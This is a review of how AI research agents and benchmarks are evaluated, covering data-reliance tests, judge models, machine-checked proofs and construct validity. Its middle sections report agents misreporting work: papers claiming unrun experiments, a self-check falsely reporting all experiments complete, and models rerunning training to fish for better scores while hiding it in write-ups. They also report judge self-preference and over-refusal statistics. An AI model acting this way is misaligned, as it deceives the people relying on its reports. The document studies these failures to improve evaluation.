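Zhang and Li prove that a scorer can't determine from a single run whether an agent's answer depended on the data. For any run on the original data, there could be two agents that both produce that run's code, outputs and answer, but only one of them would change its answer if the data were reversed. A scorer that has only the original run has to give both agents the same score, because their records are identical.

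The proof is short and very general. It rules out certainty from a single run, but the run can still provide evidence. For example, an agent that never opens the data files didn't use them. The same reasoning limits EGA, because an agent could respond properly to both edits and still ignore another change that nobody tested. Comparing several versions is still a much stronger test than reading one run.

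Reading the agents' runs can reveal other problems. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study in which researchers annotated each step of 619 reasoning tasks by chemistry agents. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and revised their output in response to contradictory evidence in 26%. The annotations show where an agent went wrong, but not whether the evidence it ignored would have changed the answer. The study didn't test models trained to reason step by step, so its figures may not apply to current agents.

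### Results on 18 questions

Zhang and Li found that 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions could be answered with a single statistic. They dropped four of these because the original data didn't support the answer key. In one, the gene named in the key wasn't in the files. The remaining 18 questions came from 13 studies. Each agent except Biomni ran three times on every version, without web access.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
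|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100% | – | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude models running in Claude Code were correct 95% of the time with the data and 83% without any data, but their EGA was only 41%. Because the models score almost as high without the data, the 95% alone is weak evidence that they are skilled at analysing data. Any benchmark builder can run the same no-data test, which doesn't require edited data.

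Random variation between runs doesn't explain the low EGA. The Claude models gave the same answer in 98% of repeated runs on the original data and kept their answer in 98% of runs on the preserved version.

The Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit when the evidence was withdrawn. The format explains part of this score, because an agent that must choose one of four options has good reason to give the answer it remembers. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the models chose it in 57% of runs with the evidence withdrawn and never on the original data. Credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. Evaluators could add this option to most multiple-choice questions with almost no extra work.

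The judge models also rewarded agents for ignoring reversed evidence. Zhang and Li gave a judge the original answer key and a shortened record of each run, without telling it that the data had been edited. In pairs where only one run followed the reversed data, the judge scored that run higher just 12% of the time, counting ties as half. This rose to 83% when they told the judge that matching the key wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer. The benchmark's ordinary scorer did no better than the judge with the original instructions, but this is almost inevitable because any new answer counts as wrong under a fixed key.

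### What changed when the gene names were hidden

The agents might have kept their old answers because they couldn't analyse the data well enough. To test this, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a code, such as G21386, using the same codes in the data, question, options and background. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use what they knew about particular genes.

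| Claude models, ten gene questions | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Credit after evidence was withdrawn | 79% | 52% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

Without the data, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. With the data, it hardly changed, so the agents could do the analysis. They also followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%. Prior knowledge therefore seems to be the main reason they had kept their old answers on these questions.

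Even with the names hidden, the models recognised one study from its background and recalled its findings. They could also still identify a deleted gene by ruling out the other three. The results suggest that replacing familiar names with codes could be a practical way for benchmark builders to test analysis, as long as the question doesn't require knowing what the genes do.

### Whether using prior knowledge is a fault

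A biologist who saw PAX7 in place of PECAM1 would probably suspect a labelling error, and would be right about these edited files. Suppose the biologist is 99.9% sure that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, and thinks that one dataset in 1,000 has these two labels swapped. Given the reversed data, a label swap and a mistaken belief about PECAM1 would be about equally likely, so the biologist would have no strong reason to switch to PAX7. The wording also favours keeping PECAM1, because the question is which marker "was used", and editing a file doesn't change what the original researchers did.

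Zhang and Li reply that EGA doesn't penalise prior knowledge and measures only whether the answer still responds to the data. That isn't quite true, because the formula gives no credit to an agent that keeps its answer on reversed data and explains why. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, was far more active in cone cells. It concluded that the gene's data looked mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. This is a reasonable response to suspicious data, but EGA counts it as a failure.

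Zhang and Li's better argument is that agents rarely explained themselves like this. Most runs that kept the old answer on reversed data never mentioned a conflict. A scientist who distrusts a measurement should say so, because otherwise readers will assume the data supported the conclusion. A fairer version of EGA would accept either the new answer or an explicit warning that the data contradict established knowledge.

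They also point out that the Claude models followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%). But the 67% average covers just seven questions. The models never followed the reversal on two of them, one of which allowed a second defensible analysis, and followed it in about 93% of runs on the other five. This suggests that the models often accept surprising but plausible data. However, they followed only 17% of reversals on two questions about how gene activity differs between groups of samples, where an unexpected result isn't obviously a mistake.

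### How far 18 questions can take the argument

Repeated runs don't make up for having few questions, because a model tends to behave the same way each time it gets the same question. If each question counted only once, the 95% confidence interval around an EGA of 41% would run from about 18% to 64%. This rough calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, but the intervals that Zhang and Li calculate for how often each model followed reversed data are almost as wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 39% to 80%.

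It is too early to rank agents by EGA. The results don't establish that weaker models rely more on the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate and had the highest EGA, but the link between lower accuracy and higher EGA was not statistically significant across the six agents. Some of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer when data was withdrawn without saying that evidence was missing. Under the strict variant, every agent had an EGA between 17% and 28%.

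The 18 questions aren't a random sample either, because Zhang and Li could use only those whose answer depends on a single statistic, which excludes about nine in ten of BAISBench's questions. Many of the 18 are about famous genes, where memory helps most. The 41% shouldn't be read as an estimate for scientific agents in general, but the study does show that an agent can score 95% while responding only weakly to the data. The much larger effect of hiding gene names is harder to attribute to chance, since both conditions used the same ten questions and the same models.

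A person has to make and check each edited version by hand. An evaluator with a large benchmark could therefore start by running every question without its data, then make edited versions of a sample of the questions that models still answer correctly.

### Data that no model can remember

Another way to remove the influence of memory is to generate new data with a known answer. Zhang and Li also used four problems from GeneBench-Pro, which contains synthetic genetics data. On these problems, the agents struggled mainly with accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its attempts on the original data, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none.

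The scoring had the opposite fault from BAISBench's. One problem asks how the strength of a DNA loop differs between two groups of samples. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87, and the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the groups, which changed the true value to −2.40, it answered −1.87. The agent had reversed its estimate correctly, but both answers fell outside the permitted margin and scored zero, the same as if it had ignored the data. Across the Claude models' runs, 53% of answers changed as the swapped data required, about as often as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other (47%).

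In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) have the agent choose which data to collect. Their benchmark simulates 200 chemical reactions, each following one of 20 possible mechanisms. In each of up to five rounds, the agent sets the starting concentrations, and the simulator produces noisy measurements. A program then reports how well each mechanism fits all the data so far. Even an agent that knows a great deal about chemistry can't tell from memory which mechanism the simulator is using.

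A run counts as correct if the true mechanism fits the data best at the end. Because the program does the fitting, the score depends on whether the agent chose informative experiments. The strongest agents beat both a fixed set of well-spread experiments and a standard optimisation method. A method that could simulate every mechanism before choosing the next experiment did better still, so the agents had room to improve.

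To find out where weaker agents fail, Kuroki and colleagues had two judge models score four steps in the agents' written reasoning: updating beliefs, telling hypotheses apart, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting its results. Weaker agents often managed the first two steps but did worse on the last two. Chemistry experts also scored 60 of the records on the last two. Their scores supported the judges on prediction but less consistently on experiment design, so the finding about design is more tentative.

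## Judging research that has no known answer

A program can check an agent's conclusion in a simulated chemistry experiment because the simulator contains the true mechanism. In open research, nobody knows the answer yet, so a scorer can judge only from the agent's paper, code and logs. A well-written paper can describe a badly designed experiment, or one that the agent never ran.

Agents tend to present their work better than they do it. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out 178 real requests to a scientific AI service, and three judge models rated each result from 0 to 10. The average was 7.33 for communication and 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and all nine models scored higher on communication. The judges also agreed less about accuracy, where two judges' scores for the same run differed by an average of 1.47 points, compared with 0.59 for communication.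 That makes sense, because judging whether a report is accurate takes more knowledge of the subject than judging whether it is clear.

### How Into the Unknown replaces the answer key

Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 projects for Lee and colleagues' Into the Unknown, the benchmark of follow-up papers described earlier. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

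Each scientist described the follow-up in two or three sentences and listed what a paper must do to count as a success. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a task description and rubrics, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits. An agent then received the description, the original paper, and its code and data. The description included every condition in the rubrics, so the agent had the judge's criteria. It could use the internet and had no time limit. Whenever it stopped, the evaluators restarted it, until it considered its work complete or had been restarted five times.

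In one task, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its results become wrong. About half the tasks are exploratory like this one. They have no single number to improve, so the agent must decide which experiments would answer the question.

The rubrics have separate conditions for integrity, completeness and success in meeting the scientist's goal. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a condition counted as met if it passed in at least three of them. As with rubrics for computer-use agents, writing the conditions before seeing any output stops the grader from choosing conditions to fit the result.

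### What was wrong with the 135 papers

No paper met every condition, but the nine agents, which wrote 15 papers each, differed widely.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers that met every integrity condition, of 15 | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
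| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The judge failed 114 papers on integrity, often for several reasons. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done.

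Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to find out how this happened. In 58 of them, the agent accepted the results of its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included only one setting. The model then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but that program used the first one's list instead of the original plan. It reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned ones had never started.

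In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. Extra time didn't seem to help, since each agent's slower papers were no better than its faster ones.

### How much of the zero comes from strict grading

An agent can meet most of the conditions and still easily end up with no passing papers. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the conditions other than integrity. If a rubric had 20 such conditions, and the agent had an independent 83.6% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 about 3% of the time and would have about a two in three chance of never doing so in 15 attempts. This is only a rough guide because real conditions aren't independent, but we can tell little from the lack of passing papers alone about how far the agents were from success.

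Many of the failures also involved record-keeping. In 128 papers, the required files or records were inadequate. The requirements included a timestamped plan written before the final runs and a separate log for each training run. The judge faulted only 83 papers for missing the scientific targets and did not fault the other 52 for this.

Strict grading makes sense for integrity, because one invented result makes a paper untrustworthy. It makes less sense for record-keeping, where a missing file may be easy to supply later. The share of conditions met is more informative there and clearly separates the agents. A human baseline would also help, but no human has written these follow-ups, so we don't know how many human papers would pass.

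### A judge model that also competed

GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and was also the agent with the best integrity results. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers and six by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also from OpenAI. No agent from another company had more than four papers pass.

Judge models can favour their own work even when evaluators hide the names. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a judge and a contestant in K-Bench, and Brueckner and colleagues measured its bias with this formula:

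self-preference = (judge's average score for itself − judge's average score for other models) − (the same difference according to the other judges)

GPT-5.6 Sol scored other models' runs about 1.0 point lower than the other two judges did, but scored its own only about 0.2 points lower, a self-preference of 0.83. That is about twice its lead over Claude Opus 5 in the final ranking, and both other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Grok 4.5 also judged its own runs, but its self-preference was only 0.11, so evaluators have to measure this bias separately for each judge.

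Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge because it was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5. When both models graded the same 52 submissions four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a consistent judge can still be biased, for example by favouring its own work every time.

They also compared the judge with the scientists. Each scientist read three anonymous papers that agents had written as follow-ups to that scientist's work. The table shows how many criticisms the scientists made, how many of them the rubrics addressed, and how many of those the judge agreed with.

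| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Addressed in the rubrics | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge detects many of the faults that scientists care about, but it is much worse at assessing quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge rated this part highly because it compared the paper with earlier work.

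The study counted only criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper on every condition would have agreed with the scientists at least as often as this one did. The papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study also can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is lenient with its own papers. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its lead may well be real. Asking scientists to check the integrity verdicts on its 15 papers would help settle how much. Self-preference can't explain the main result, though, because the judge failed all of its own papers too.

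### Asking the authors of an unpublished paper

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied on human reviewers instead. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, and the agent can't look up their findings.

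The authors gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One question was how to detect a change in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents handled nearly all of the engineering without help, and both human reviewers found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The setup's AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for reasons the human reviewers also gave, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same problems.

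Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by Claude Opus 4.8, but all 15 of its papers in Into the Unknown failed on integrity. The results differ partly because the two studies used different definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that the agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its findings more attractive. The integrity rubrics in Into the Unknown also penalise a paper that describes its code incorrectly, so failing them doesn't prove deception. The setup may also have mattered, because Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check its helpers, and it caught five results that the helpers had made up or misreported.

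Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The papers were probably bad enough that these biases didn't change the verdict, but a borderline paper would be harder to judge fairly.

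Blind peer review would remove some of the bias, but it is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

### Measuring agents against a human discovery

A numerical target makes grading easier while leaving the method open. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. The yardstick was a recent human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and the first two models tested had never seen the SDPO paper. The score is the share of the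 human improvement that the agent achieved:

share of gain = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline scores 50, SDPO scores 60 and the agent's method scores 53.5, the agent has achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved that share on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the share fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours of computing.

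Even with a numerical target, people had to check how the agents got their results. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Epoch AI excluded these gains, but a program that read only the final score would have counted them.

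An unseen paper is a useful test only until newer models have trained on it. GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score, but it had built on part of SDPO and had searched the code for the method's name. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of its score to memory. Even models that knew the method didn't fully match the original result, which suggests that models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

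SDPO is also a demanding comparison because it is a published success. Many human attempts to improve training presumably fail, so a share of 15% doesn't show how agents compare with a typical researcher with the same resources. Testing agents against a single method also gives no credit for discoveries that are useful in other ways.

### Real requests and separate stages

The K-Bench requests are for much shorter jobs than writing a paper. Each is the first message that a user of K-Dense Web, a commercial research service, sent in a session, along with any attached files. Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the company, drew 200 sessions at random and kept the 178 that all nine models completed. The judges read a log of each run and opened any files it produced. Checking the files matters because 47.9% of the runs produced none, which a well-written answer could hide.

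A score of 8 is supposed to mean that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the strictest rated 22.2% of runs fully successful and the most lenient 48.9%. No person scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which judge is closest to what scientists would accept. The rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute scores, except at the top, where GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own work affects the result. Outsiders can't repeat the test on new models because the requests are private.

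AstaBench, a 2025 suite from the Allen Institute for AI, has separate tests for stages of research such as searching the literature, writing code and analysing data, and it also tests some whole projects. Real requests to the institute's own agents inspired some of the problems. Testing a single stage is cheaper than testing a whole project, shows where an agent is weak, and often lets graders compare the agent's work with a reference answer.

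But good scores on each stage don't guarantee a good project. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could review literature, run experiments and propose sensible hypotheses. They mainly failed at the decisions that connect these stages, such as when an idea deserved a better test and when to start again. A test of whether an agent can do research therefore needs to include some whole projects, even if most of it covers separate stages.

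### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics is the main exception, because a program can check a new result even when nobody knew the answer. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is true given those axioms, no matter who or what found the proof. Unlike a judge model's verdict, Lean's is the same every time and doesn't depend on how well the argument is written.

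*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), treats this as the purest case of a wider pattern. It finds that AI discoveries are easiest to trust when an independent check, rather than the model's own judgment, decides whether a result counts.

A Lean proof doesn't show that the formal statement is the one people meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone wrote this in Lean for all natural numbers and forgot to exclude 0, which is a natural number in Lean, Lean would accept a one-line disproof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The disproof is correct but doesn't apply to Fermat's theorem. In research mathematics, the statement may depend on long definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake.

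A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though this usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof. The evaluator should also check the proof for gaps and added assumptions. Lean allows both, but it can list what a proof depends on. The evaluator can write the formal statement before the agent starts, to prevent it from proving a convenient variant. The rubrics in *Into the Unknown* follow the same principle.

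Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. It accepts a proof that 17 is prime just as it accepts the solution to a famous problem. Starting from a list of well-known open problems partly solves this, because mathematicians already want the answers.

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how hard it is for people to check large numbers of AI-written proofs. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced publishable results on about 9%. Reporting the number of attempts is good practice, because the successes alone wouldn't show how often the model fails.

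Within 24 hours, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4% of the total, but it isn't a valid estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have checked all the papers in a day. One mathematician spending a full working day on each paper would need about three years to read them all.

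A paper with a Lean proof takes less work to review, because readers can concentrate on the statement. AI can now produce mathematical results without such proofs faster than people can review them.

### When the check is a physical experiment

In laboratory science, someone has to make the compound or grow the cells and then measure the result. Into the Unknown avoids this by using only projects that an agent can complete in code, so its results don't show how well agents would do at laboratory work.

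An experiment gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's evaluation, which matters because models can be bad at evaluating chemistry. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

Unlike a Lean proof, a measurement needs interpretation. In 2023, A-Lab, an automated laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned whether the compounds had been identified correctly. Identifying what the robots had made required an analysis that could itself be wrong. A failed experiment can also be ambiguous, because the idea may be wrong or the procedure may have gone badly.

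Few research systems have such a check built in. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, mostly for computational research, and judged that nine could run the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising on their own. Only one of the nine included outside validation in that cycle, and it predates agents based on language models. Most of the others reran their own code and used the results. The two people who classified the systems agreed less about autonomy than about which files were public, so these numbers are approximate.

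The figures on public files are more reliable, and they show that even computational work is often hard to check. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

Evaluators could avoid running some new experiments by adapting the shadow evaluation. A laboratory with unpublished results could ask an agent to choose between several possible experiments and predict their outcomes, then compare the predictions with its existing measurements. This would be quick and hard to pass from memory. However, it would only cover experiments the laboratory had already thought of, so if the agent proposed a better one, someone would still need to run it.

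## Do separate benchmarks measure separate abilities?

Evaluators build separate tests for image generation, computer use and scientific research because they assume these are separate abilities. If one ability determined all the scores, a cheap text quiz could replace a desktop benchmark that costs $72 per task to run. Evaluators can partly test this assumption by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models.

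### What agreement between benchmarks can show

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check psychological tests against each other. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities.

Suppose 20 models take two tests of computer use and two sets of science questions. The table shows invented rank correlations between the results.

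| | Desktop A | Desktop B | Science A | Science B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop A | 1 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Desktop B | | 1 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Science A | | | 1 | 0.86 |

The two desktop benchmarks correlate at 0.85 and the two science benchmarks at 0.86, so they pass the convergent test. But the four correlations between a desktop benchmark and a science benchmark also average 0.85, so the benchmarks fail the discriminant test. A science benchmark would predict a model's rank on Desktop B just as well as the other desktop benchmark would. If the desktop-science correlations had averaged 0.30, the benchmarks would have passed both tests.

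Failing the discriminant test doesn't prove that the abilities are the same, because the benchmarks might share something else, such as their format. Passing both tests doesn't prove validity either, since two science benchmarks could agree because both reward memory. Evaluators therefore also need measures such as evidence-grounded accuracy, which checks whether answers depend on the data.

### What benchmark builders report

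*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 35.2% of benchmark papers compared their benchmark with others that test something similar. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences.

About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed definition. About 47% presented no evidence of construct validity, although the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as an argument that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

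These shares are approximate, since agreement was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.52) when a second reviewer read 46 of the papers. The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 on benchmarks for language models, including some with images, but excludes audio and video. It therefore provides little evidence about tests of media generation, and most of the computer-use and research benchmarks described earlier are too recent to be in it.

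### How item response theory works

Item response theory can test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing by looking at answers to single questions. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

On a question with a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance, and a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance. Arenas use the same curve for their ratings, with an opposing model in place of the question. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the record of which models answered which questions correctly.

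A fuller version, which Jo and Wilson describe, adds a number a for how well each question separates strong models from weak ones:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aθ − b)))

If a and b are both 3, the same three models have chances of 95%, 50% and 5%, so an evaluator learns much more from one answer. In the simple version, two models that answer the same questions and get the same number right always have the same estimated ability. The fuller version gives a higher estimate to the model that got the more informative questions right.

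### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four on which the answer format seemed to determine the ranking, leaving 48.

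For 37 of these, they could also apply the simple form of item response theory. They took two benchmarks at a time, hid 20% of the results, and predicted the hidden results in two ways. One gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. The table shows the average gain in AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy.

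| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were no more distinct from each other than two reasoning benchmarks were. Similarly, when summarization was left out, rank correlations between capability benchmarks with the same label were no stronger than those between benchmarks with different labels, as in the invented table. The two summarization benchmarks did stand apart, but they also share a measure of word overlap that no other benchmark in the final set uses, and this scoring method may explain the difference.

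Refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) were the most distinct pair. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. General caution would explain part of this, because it raises one score and lowers the other. But the correlation is far from −1, so measuring both gives more information than measuring only one.

Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly, and some of the labels may be wrong. For example, a question in BBQ, a test of social bias, might tell the model that Maria and John both go to the gym, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is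 often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

Desai and colleagues also conclude that scoring format can matter more than the concept being tested. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether two benchmarks both used a judge model predicted their similarity better than whether they shared a label. But all the judge-scored benchmarks were refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark used another format, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the judge from that of the concept.

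Their results on bias are more convincing. Gender bias scores correlated much more strongly with racial bias scores from the same benchmark than with gender bias scores from other benchmarks. The same problem could arise with images or video. If two image benchmarks use the same vision-language model as a judge, their scores may agree because they share its mistakes.

### The case for one general factor

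Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. In language models' scores, one factor usually dominates. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for a related measure, though with only five benchmarks and 19 models.

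*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this by giving each model one capability number. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index similarly uses a logistic curve for each benchmark to convert a model's overall capability into an expected score. Such an index can compare models released years apart, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It also predicts most benchmark scores well. A new benchmark that only reproduces the index's ranking therefore adds little information about which model is better, despite the expense of building it.

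The number of factors is still disputed. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one analysis of language models found three factors and another found only one. It argues that such analyses need a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people. Even when one factor dominates, there can be others. *AGC-Bench* (2026) identifies a common factor in the creativity scores of 83 models that remains after statistically removing their reasoning ability.

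The best evidence on computer use comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. One general component explained about half the variation in its data. A much smaller second component separated agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and another desktop test, from benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 scored highest on this second component, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores, so the result only weakly suggests that computer use is a partly separate ability.

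Even a strong general factor doesn't show that there is one general ability. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for such a factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Scores would rise together in both worlds. The difference matters for a new ability, because in the contingent world a model could excel at everything its developers had worked on and still fail at something they had neglected.

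### What is left after size and release date

Large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, which can make unrelated tests look alike. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.90 with model size. The correlation that remains among models of the same size is

(0.85 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) = 0.04 / 0.19 = 0.21

Desai and colleagues didn't make this kind of correction, and their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some of the agreement between their knowledge and reasoning benchmarks could therefore come from comparing very large models with very small ones.

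Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that appeared online in February 2026, argues that the general factor largely reflects model size. The thesis proposes a structured capabilities model, which assumes that size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. This approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that correcting for model size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48, a substantial drop, though the tests still had a good deal in common.

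Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The August 2026 study took scores on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu calls these four "economic" benchmarks and asks whether they measure something distinct. The main analysis uses 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12. (A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.)

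In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The standard procedure kept only one factor, both before and after correcting for release date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share, or 59.6% after the correction. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

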